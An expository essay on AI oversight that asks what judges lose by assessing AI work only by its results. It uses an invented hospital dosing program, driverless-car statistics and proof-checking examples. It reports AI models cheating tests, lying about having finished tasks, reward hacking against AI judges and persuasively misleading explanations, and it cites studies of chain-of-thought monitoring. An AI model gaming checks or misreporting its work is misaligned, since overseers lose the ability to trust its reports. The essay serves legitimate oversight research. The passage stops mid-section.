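# What evaluators lose by judging AI outcomes without hearing the AI's arguments

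## Judging by results and judging by reasons

Before anyone relies on an AI system's work, a judge has to decide whether it is good enough. The judge may be a person, such as a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis, or another AI model, since developers increasingly use models to grade other models' work. Scalable oversight is the field that studies how a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger system.

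The difficulty is that a strong model can offer arguments for its work, sound or not, that the judge could not have come up with and cannot fully check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions long derivations and audits of long schedules, and points out that reading such an argument is not enough to decide whether to accept its claim. An explanation also may not describe how the model actually reached its answer.

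Some people fear that an AI's arguments could deceive listeners, not just confuse them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a politician whose AI adviser has been surprisingly right many times and then tells a lie about a human colleague that looks just like its good advice. A commenter objected that politicians already have biased technical advisers, whose influence is limited, and expected serious trouble only once decision makers can no longer follow the subject at all. The poster replied that the AI might not need much rhetorical skill, because the politician would be persuaded mostly by its record of being right. Both think the danger arises when the listener can no longer check the advice. The worry has some experimental support. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues,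 2026) found that AI judges on average rejected fewer wrong answers about images when a plausible explanation was attached.

An insulated judge hears no arguments from the AI and decides on other grounds, so the AI can't argue the judge into a mistake. But the judge might miss an argument that was true, or one that was the only place where a flaw was easy to see.

### An invented example: the dosing program

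The following case is invented. A hospital asks an AI to rewrite the program that calculates drug doses from patients' weights. The new program fixes several old errors and gives the right dose to all but one patient in 5,000. The remaining errors occur because the program treats every recorded weight as kilograms, but a few records, copied from a small clinic that the hospital took over, are in pounds. A child who weighs 20 kilograms is listed there as 44 and gets 2.2 times the proper dose.

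The AI also wrote a page explaining its changes. One sentence says the code assumes all weights are in kilograms. A pharmacist who reads it and remembers the old clinic will find the flaw.

Suppose a hospital uses a program with a flaw that gives each patient a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a wrong dose. If the hospital treats 1,000 patients a month, the chance of a month with no wrong doses is 0.9998 to the power of 1,000, or about 82%. Someone who looks only at results probably won't notice the flaw that month, because the results will be the same as those of a flawless program.

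The example favors explanations because this AI states its assumption. A different AI might have written that it had checked the units in every record when it had not. A reader who trusted that explanation would be worse off than one who never read it.

### What each judge sees

The hospital could set up its judge in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the judge sees | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
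| Outcome-only judging | The consequences of the work and nothing else | How patients fared, according to the incident log |
| Answer-only judging | The work itself, without any case for it | The program's code |
| Consultancy | The work and one AI's case for it, with nobody arguing against | The code and the explanation, perhaps with answers to questions |
| Debate | The work, the case for it, and a second AI's attack or rival answer | All of that, plus an objection about the old clinic's records |
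| Process-based oversight | The steps that produced the work | Each design decision, including the one about kilograms |
| Reading the chain of thought | The text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts | Working notes in which the AI may have wondered about units |

The judges are ordered by how much of the AI's text they read. The first reads none of it, and the last reads even text the AI did not address to a judge. This order does not reflect how much each judge knows, because the outcome-only judge knows what happened to the patients and the others do not.

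A person who questions a chatbot about its own answer and then decides whether to accept it is already in a consultancy, as Zhang and colleagues observe. The laboratory version is often harsher. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made their consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also ran "open" consultancy, where the model picks the answer it will defend. It matters which version an experiment used, because an adviser made to defend wrong answers half the time is worse than the advisers most people have.

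Debates vary in the same way. Kenton and colleagues had two models defend opposing answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and argues for it, while an AI critic looks for faults and may agree if it finds none.

Process-based oversight judges whether work was produced in the right way. Ought, a research organisation that favours it, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, although they had not seen a series of similar telescopes succeed. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Its overseer scores each action by how useful it seems likely to be later, and the action's actual results may not affect the score. This is nearly the opposite of judging by outcomes alone. The AI may explain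 beforehand why its action is a good idea, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make it easier for a single bad action to win approval.

A chain of thought differs from an argument in its intended reader. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiments reasoned in private before they wrote their speeches, and the judge saw only the speeches. Someone who reads the private text might catch what a speech leaves out, if the text is informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines this condition using the conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the final output. This quantity measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. If it is zero, reading the chain of thought doesn't help predict what the model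 will do. A legible chain of thought may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility and leaves faithfulness to separate tests.

### Outcomes and answers

Judging an AI "by its results" could mean either of the two insulated arrangements, and they fail differently. The answer-only judge can read the dosing program on the first day, before it has hurt anyone. But the program's flaw is a missing conversion from pounds, and pounds appear nowhere in the code. To notice the flaw, the judge would have to know that the clinic's records use pounds. The outcome-only judge doesn't need to understand code, but has to wait until a patient gets a wrong dose and somebody records the harm.

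That last condition is easy to forget. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes plans that look excellent on camera because they include tampering with the camera. The hospital's incident log can be wrong without any tampering. If the nurses attribute an overdose to the patient's illness, the log won't show it.

The vocabulary of machine learning blurs the distinction. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) calls feedback outcome-based when it concerns only the final answer, which in that paper is a whole number that a script can compare with an answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 if not. The definition doesn't specify how the verifier decides whether an answer is correct. If the verifier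 uses an answer key or runs a program against a set of tests, the reward reflects an actual outcome, namely how the work did on a test. If the verifier is a person or a model who looks at the answer and forms an opinion, this is answer-only judging, even though the reward is called an outcome reward.

(The border between work and argument can be blurry as well. A mathematical proof is an argument, but when the task was to prove something it is also the work. An answer-only judge of mathematics may therefore read pages of reasoning, and goes without only the further plea that the reasoning is right.)

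For a design that really does rest on outcomes, one can look at Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An Oracle in their sense is an AI that can only answer questions, and they assume the worst about it, namely that some answer it could give would lead people to set it free. Usually people do read its answer, but only after the Oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Now and then, at random, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction. The reward is

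R = I<sub>E</sub> · S(F, o),

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true value of the thing in question, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the Oracle earns reward only when there is no reader to manipulate. (The automatic scorer must itself resist tampering.) The price is a narrow range of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, in the hidden cases, someone goes ahead and tries the treatment.

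Most experiments that compare judgments with and without arguments test judging by the answer alone, or something close to it, rather than judging by results. They do so because a researcher with an answer key can score thousands of verdicts in an afternoon without giving any patient a treatment. In Cai and colleagues' study, judges who get no explanation see an image, a question and a proposed answer. The nearest equivalent in Elasky and colleagues' study sees a problem and a proposed solution. Kenton and colleagues' unaided judge picks between two possible answers to a question, which tests whether the judge can solve the problem as much as whether it can assess somebody else's solution. None of these judges sees the consequences of an answer, so their scores are weak evidence about a judge who sees only consequences.

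*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, starting from the idea that the value of advice often depends on what happens after someone acts on it. A language model played shoppers who consulted a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service, either immediately or after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero, meaning they too often bought things that didn't meet their requirements. Training on the later ratings raised the benefit above zero. The raters knew the whole conversation in both conditions, so the experiment is good evidence for adding consequences to what a judge sees, but little evidence about removing the arguments.

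### Accepting work and rewarding a model

The purpose of the verdict also matters. The hospital has to accept or reject one program. A false acceptance, or approving a flawed program, means overdoses, while a false rejection, or turning down a sound one, means the hospital keeps its old errors. The hospital can weigh one harm against the other, and it can reverse its decision next month.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a score that makes the model more or less likely to behave the same way again. Zhang and colleagues note that much of the research on scalable oversight is meant for this use. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer faces a choice more like the hospital's. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, because a false acceptance rewards flawed work, while a false rejection only withholds a deserved reward.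 That seems right for occasional errors, but less clearly so for systematic ones. A judge who rejects everything unfamiliar will train a model to avoid unfamiliar ideas, including excellent ones, and Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a possible drawback of their method.

Training also makes a judge's errors matter more than they would in a single decision. The model makes many attempts, and whatever earns a high score becomes more common, whether or not it deserved the score. Scoring well by exploiting errors in the scoring is known as reward hacking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that it appeared in every setup in which they trained a single model directly against an AI judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose for a time and then fell. An error that would fool the hospital's judge once in a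 thousand programs might do no harm there but ruin a training run, because the model would learn to exploit it repeatedly.

A developer can listen to an AI during training but not during use, or the reverse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton let a critic argue before the judge during training and then drop the critic, so users get only the first model's solution. Armstrong and O'Rourke let people read the Oracle's answers but reward it only for answers that nobody read.

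How much a judge loses by not hearing the AI's arguments depends on the work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts research that people can check by experiment or formal proof with research they can evaluate only by "just thinking about it". A judge who refuses to hear reasons has almost nothing to go on when evaluating the second kind. The dosing program is a more awkward case, since it produces results every day and they are nearly always good. Which work can a judge certify from its results, and when does excluding the AI's argument also remove the evidence of a flaw?

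## When results alone can certify the work

A judge who hears no arguments loses little if the results already contain everything the arguments could have added. For that to be true, the effects that matter must be visible, complete, and available in time, and the AI must be unable to fake them. They must also be repeatable, unless a wrong judgment would do little harm, and the judge must measure them against the right standard. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

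### What can go wrong with a result

People can miss an effect even when they look for it. If an AI's advice on hygiene spares a ward five infections a year, no patient knows that they would otherwise have been infected. The ward can only compare its infection count with earlier years or with a similar ward, and normal variation easily hides a difference of five.

A result can also be clear but come too late. Carlsmith mentions business strategies. The money a strategy makes eventually shows whether it worked, but training an AI on that signal means waiting a long time for each data point and getting few of them. At the hospital, doses that are slightly too high might damage patients' kidneys over ten years, but the hospital has to choose a program now.

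An accurate record may leave things out. The hospital might test its program only on its own patients and never on those from the old clinic. It might carefully count wrong doses but never notice that the program lets any visitor on the network read the patients' files.

One good result may be luck, but a judge who can repeat the task many times learns how often it goes well. If failures do little harm, the judge may not need to know that in advance, so they can try the AI's output and keep it if it works. Relying on results becomes a problem when there is only one try and failure would be disastrous. Carlsmith contrasts two mistakes in AI development. Developers can start another training run if a flaw ruins the first, but they may not get a second attempt if the flaw is in the case for believing that a powerful AI is safe to release.

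Results can't certify the work if the AI can tamper with the evidence, and this is a realistic concern. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when its coding task was impossible.

A wrong standard can be harder to notice because the results look fine. Suppose the hospital's testers compare the program's doses with the correct doses for the recorded weights. The dose for the child listed at 44 passes, since it is right for someone who weighs 44 kilograms. But the test only checks doses against the records, and the hospital needs a dose that is right for the child's actual weight.

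The tasks below run roughly from the easiest to certify to the hardest.

| Task | What the judge can look at | Where trouble is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number | The product of the factors | Almost nowhere |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | The proof checker's verdict | The formal statement may not mean what people think |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | A laboratory measurement | Binding is not the final goal |
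| Driving a car | Crashes per million miles | Deaths are too rare to count quickly |
| Forecasting next month's events | What happens next month | Rare events, and forecasts that influence events |
| Recommending a long-range policy | Early signs | Effects come late, and history runs only once |
| Finding out whether a future AI is safe | Tests on weaker systems or in artificial settings | Nobody can safely wait for the real outcome |

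### Work that a check can settle

Ask an AI for the factors of 8,051 and suppose it answers 83 and 97. The judge multiplies them, gets 8,051, and has finished. With a number of several hundred digits, finding the factors can take an enormous computation, but multiplying them still takes a computer a fraction of a second. No speech by the AI could make the answer any more right, so the judge gives up nothing by refusing to hear one. (The judge does have to reject 1 × 8,051. If the task was to find prime factors, a computer can quickly check that they are prime.)

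Even when an AI's answer can be checked directly, as when it factors a number, the check certifies only that answer. Suppose a bank wants to know whether the AI has found a general method of factoring, which would break some widely used encryption. One factored number is poor evidence, because it may have been unusually easy to factor. The bank would need to pick more numbers itself for the AI to factor, or ask the AI how its method works.

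Lean, a programming language used to write mathematical proofs, allows something similar for theorems. A small core program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. The outcome of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how compelling it is. But a proof in ordinary prose has to persuade a reader, and Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make.

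Someone still needs to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions 1/x + 1/y + 1/z, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone writes this in Lean and declares all the numbers, including the fractions, to be natural numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. For every n above 4, the equation then holds with x = y = z = 2 because both sides are 0, and the cases 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would correctly accept a proof a few lines long, but the statement it proved would be worthless.

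The judge still has much less to check. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but the judge has to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on, and check that the proof adds no extra axioms. A remark from the AI that division rounds down in this statement would help the judge read it correctly, so a judge who refuses all commentary can lose something even in mathematics.

Outside mathematics, evaluators can judge a designed protein by testing it in a laboratory. Suppose a company wants a protein that binds to a molecule on the surface of a virus. The laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it binds to the target. A failed design uses up only some materials and a few days, so the company can try a hundred designs and keep the ten that work. Because each failure does so little harm, the AI's reasons for believing in a particular design are hardly worth reading.

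The company wants more than a protein that binds. The protein might also stick to many other molecules, break down within minutes in the blood, or provoke the immune system. Researchers can test for these problems, but the tests get slower and more expensive, and they end with trials on patients, whom errors can harm. Researchers can therefore certify from the first measurement that a protein binds, long before they know whether it is a good medicine.

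### How many good results are enough

Unlike a multiplication, the dosing program will fail on rare occasions, and the judge has to infer how often from a run of successes.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance equal to 5%:

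(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a judge can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a system with any higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

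At the dosing program's error rate of 1 in 5,000, the chance that 3,000 patients pass without incident is about 55%, so three clean months are very weak evidence against a flaw of this size. For 95% assurance, the hospital needs about 15,000 patients without a wrong dose, which takes fifteen months. If one patient does get a wrong dose, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the hospital needs almost 24,000 patients to make the same claim. Either way, the claim is only that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000, so a hospital that treats 12,000 patients a year could still have two overdoses a year.

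The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use. The wrong doses all go to patients from the old clinic. If those patients mostly come in for winter check-ups, a hospital that starts counting in April could record thousands of correct doses that have no bearing on the old clinic's patients. If the hospital takes over a second clinic that weighs people in pounds, the old count stops being useful.

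### Driverless cars

Road deaths show how fast the required numbers grow. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organization RAND, did the same calculation for driverless cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, which is how many miles driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

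Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years at the human death rate. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

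Ten years later, there is a driving record to compare with these figures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with average human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, differences too large to be explained by chance. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58.

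The mileage is still too short to judge deaths alone. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles, and even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Waymo's safety page groups deaths with serious injuries. Serious crashes have fallen sharply, so deaths have probably fallen too, but this is an inference from a more common harm to a rarer one. It could be wrong if the software had an unusual fault that nearly always kills.

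The size of the improvement depends on the standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes, the reduction was larger in San Francisco, at 90%, than in Phoenix, at 71%. The cars did much better than human drivers in both studies, but a judge asking which city had improved more would get opposite answers depending on the study.

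Both of these standards are based on ordinary human driving, including that of drunk and distracted drivers. In other work, Waymo compares its cars with an imagined driver who is sober and always watching the road, which is a harder test. The record also covers limited conditions. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, the company's cities get almost no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped roads.

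None of this record existed when the first car set off with nobody at the wheel. Waymo explains that it decides before each software release whether the system is safe enough, on the basis of a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The crash figures serve to confirm the decision afterwards. Someone therefore had to accept an argument before the results could come in. (Old miles also count for new software only if one believes that the changes made nothing worse.)

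If a regulator had insisted on results before allowing driverless cars on the road, the cars could not have driven the miles needed to produce those results. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that cars that go on the road early may improve faster and save more lives in the end, but that a bad crash could turn the public against them and stop the whole industry.

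### Software that must almost never fail

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers programs of the kind that control aircraft, with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. A program that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a decent estimate.

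Repairing faults as they turn up does not make the plan workable. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose chance of failing on an input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. They assumed that it would keep improving at the same pace, in which case it would need 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

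Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that get inputs slowly in normal use but that testers can run much faster. If a program gets one input a day in use but can handle ten a second in a test, the wait for the first failure shrinks from over a million years to about sixteen months. The dosing program is such a system. It takes a tenth of a second per record, so testers can run 15,000 old patient records in 25 minutes.

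Somebody has to know the right dose for every record, though, and Butler and Finelli note that checking the answers often takes longer than producing them. The hospital would be tempted to calculate those doses from the recorded weights, but then its fast test would contain the same mistake as the program. A nurse could find the flaw by weighing patients, but much more slowly than ten patients a second.

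### Forecasts and policies

A judge who doesn't hear the AI's arguments can still evaluate short-range forecasts fairly well, because each one soon turns out right or wrong. Suppose an AI gives a 90% chance to each of 100 unrelated events next month. If its probabilities are accurate, about 90 of the events will happen, give or take 3. If the true chance is only 75%, about 75 will. The judge can tell these cases apart by the end of the month.

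Rare events are again hard to judge by results. Out of 100 events with a 3% chance, about three happen, which is hard to distinguish from the one or so expected at 1%, yet the difference matters a great deal to an insurer setting prices. A forecast can also influence the event, as when predicting a bank run leads depositors to withdraw their money. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle was designed to avoid that problem by earning a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

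A government might ask an AI which pension reform will leave the country best off in 2060. It needs the answer now, even though the question will in a sense have a definite answer by then. For this reason, Carlsmith counts predictions about the far future among the things people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Even waiting until 2060 would not fully settle the question, because the country will have tried only one reform, and nobody will see how its pensioners would have fared under another.

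Governments make do with pilot schemes and early signs, such as how much people save in the first few years. Somebody still has to argue about whether savings in 2030 predict poverty in 2060, and a judge who looks only at the savings figures has assumed, without noticing, that they do.

To get some results sooner, Carlsmith suggests having a model forecast events that have already happened but aren't in its training data, then scoring its answers. This is cheap for events of the past few months, but a test over decades needs a model trained only on old text, which costs far more. Either test gives the judge a track record, but the future may differ from the past in the respects that matter.

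### Work whose quality stays hidden

Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can tell how good they are. A buyer can see the color of a shirt before paying for it, and finds out how a restaurant meal tastes by eating it. With a credence good, the buyer can't tell even afterwards. For example, a mechanic says a car needs a new part and fits one, and the car runs well. It would have run equally well if the old part had been fine, so a driver who judges mechanics by results can't tell an honest one from a dishonest one.

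AI systems can supply many credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after the purchase. A company might ask for a security review of its software and have no break-in that year, but companies that skip the review usually have no break-in either. A couple might ask for a will that no one ever contests. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers gave more useful ratings once they knew how the purchase had turned out. Buyers of a credence good would know no more about its quality when they rated it later than when they first rated it.

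People who buy such goods tend to look for evidence outside the result. The driver can ask to see the worn part or take the mechanic's diagnosis to a second garage. An insulated judge can also get a second opinion, but has no argument from the AI to bring to it.

### Research on whether a future AI is safe

Research spans this whole scale, and Carlsmith sorts it by how people can check it. In "number go up" work, the aim is to improve a figure, such as how well a model predicts internet text, and a judge can look at the figure. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes mathematics as well as physics and biology, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was good or whether a hypothesis fits the data. People have still agreed about a great deal in these fields, because they can run another experiment or check the calculation. In conceptual research, such as philosophy,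 they can do neither, and they go on disagreeing.

This classification doesn't depend on how deep the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the most basic concepts in physics, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. A question can also change category. Some ideas about how AIs might deceive their trainers were untestable when first proposed, but models are now capable enough for researchers to run experiments on them.

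Bowkis and colleagues instead distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success and a right answer that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria but can still be easy to judge. People recognize a picture of a bus without trouble, for example, though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, where human judgment goes wrong systematically. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

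Physicists could be wrong about the ether for decades without doing serious harm. In research on whether the next AI is safe, the outcome that matters is whether that AI does serious harm when it has the chance, and nobody can responsibly give it that chance just to find out. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, measurements of what goes on inside the model, and experiments on weaker systems. According to Bowkis and colleagues, one of the tasks people do badly is judging how much a good score on these substitutes reveals about the real danger.

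Adding up evidence can also mislead, because separate studies may share the same error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten research papers each have a 30% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous AI safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every paper find the AI safe, then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to engineers who wanted to make software ultra-reliable by having separate teams write backup versions. They pointed out that the calculation worked only if the versions failed independently, which no feasible experiment could establish.

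Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about how much experiments can contribute to safety research. Carlsmith argues that AIs could do a huge amount of experimental work that people can check, and that some of it could go into finding better ways to check the rest. Bowkis and colleagues reply to this kind of plan that even experiments that look clear-cut involve many small decisions, such as which bad behaviors to look for and how to interpret what a model did. They seem right about that, though biology has the same problem and has made progress anyway. But safety researchers, unlike biologists, don't have the freedom to be wrong about the final question, whether an AI is safe, and try again. The two works are closer on that question, since Carlsmith agrees that answering it partly means thinking through how different kinds of evidence fit together.

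Both propose practicing on questions with known answers. For example, researchers could give an AI a research problem that scientists solved after its training data ended, and see whether non-experts who work with the AI reach the right result. A judge could learn from many such trials how often the AI's research is sound. But to rely on that figure, the judge would have to assume that the AI does equally well on questions about systems more capable than any that exist. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly without already being able to grade the answers.

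## Flaws that a good result does not show

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick turns 16/62 into 1/2, but the right answer is 8/31. A judge who sees only the first answer can't tell whether this person understands fractions.

Flawed work can produce a good result in other ways too. A program may work only on the tests it will be given, do harm that nobody measures, or fail only under rare conditions. The AI may have altered the measurement or just been lucky. These possibilities matter when the judge treats the result as evidence about unchecked cases, as a hospital does when it approves a program for next year's patients. They don't matter to someone who only wanted to know what 16/64 is.

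### Right answers from invalid reasoning

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists unsound ways a small model reached right answers to competition problems, and gives the fraction as an example. Most often, the model took a step without checking that the problem allowed it, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. It might also assume that a triangle was equilateral in a problem where the largest possible triangle happened to be equilateral.

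In the strangest cases, the "miracle steps" of the title, the model wrote confused algebra and then suddenly stated the correct answer. When the researchers made the model answer with no working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorized some of the answers.

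Studies differ widely on how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), experienced olympiad contestants marked the proofs behind models' right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores for final answers. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, so a judge who saw only the answers would have missed a large difference between them. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked 117 right answers to olympiad-style problems and found sound reasoning behind only 49.6%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged the reasoning to be flawed in about 26% of a smaller model's correct responses.

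*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest drop. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of final answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed a check of the steps. For o3, the figures were 37.0% and 21.0%. Four AI judges each checked for one kind of error, and a solution failed if any judge flagged one. They most often flagged a gap in the logic, which may only mean that the model left a step out of its write-up. The 6.0% therefore probably understates how often the model reasoned well.

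*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), however, found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. It attributes this to the problems having so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. When models instead had to pick the better of two responses, they often picked correctly but gave a flawed reason.

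The fewer possible answers a question has, the more often a right answer is just a guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest. If the questions are yes-or-no, it gets about 80 right, and a quarter of those are guesses. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, fewer than one right answer in a thousand is a guess. This is why *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built from research problems, counts only formal proofs and doesn't report how often models give the right yes-or-no answer.

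But some of Mang and colleagues' problems had answers from 0 to 999, and the model still reached the answers without a valid derivation. A large number of possible answers protects the judge against blind guessing, but much less against a model that has partly memorized the answer.

The problem seems to shrink as models improve. Mang and colleagues tried stronger models on 32 problems that the small model had got right only by unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers, but in only 4 of GPT-5's 29. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models were very good at guessing whether a proof was correct but much worse when they had to justify the verdict. The gap was smaller for the best models. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

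### Code that passes its tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A program can pass by storing the expected outputs and returning them, without calculating anything. Models do try to cheat, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did on impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

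Hiding the tests makes this kind of cheating much harder. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), it grades each repair with tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. An AI that can't see the tests can't copy their answers, but its repair may still be too narrow or may damage something that no test covers.

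METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, studied how often this happens (METR, 2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written repairs and some human repairs that the projects had adopted, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so their decisions were noisy. After adjusting for that, METR found that they would have turned down about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

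Many of the rejections were about style or the project's conventions, so it doesn't follow that half of the repairs didn't work. In other cases the repair broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, which the tests should have caught. METR points out that the AI had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

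An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 repairs METR reviewed was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, and one of those lacked the main function the task asked for. The other problems were mostly things like missing documentation, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a repair that had passed the tests.

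Human approval is an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 bug fixes that projects had accepted, in which acceptance was a weak indicator of the quality of the code afterwards. Some tests also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

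### Harm that nobody measures and failures that need a trigger

A repair that breaks other code does harm that the test doesn't measure, and the same thing can happen when an AI trains another AI. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship program in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattering agreement with users, out of smaller models. For all ten, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

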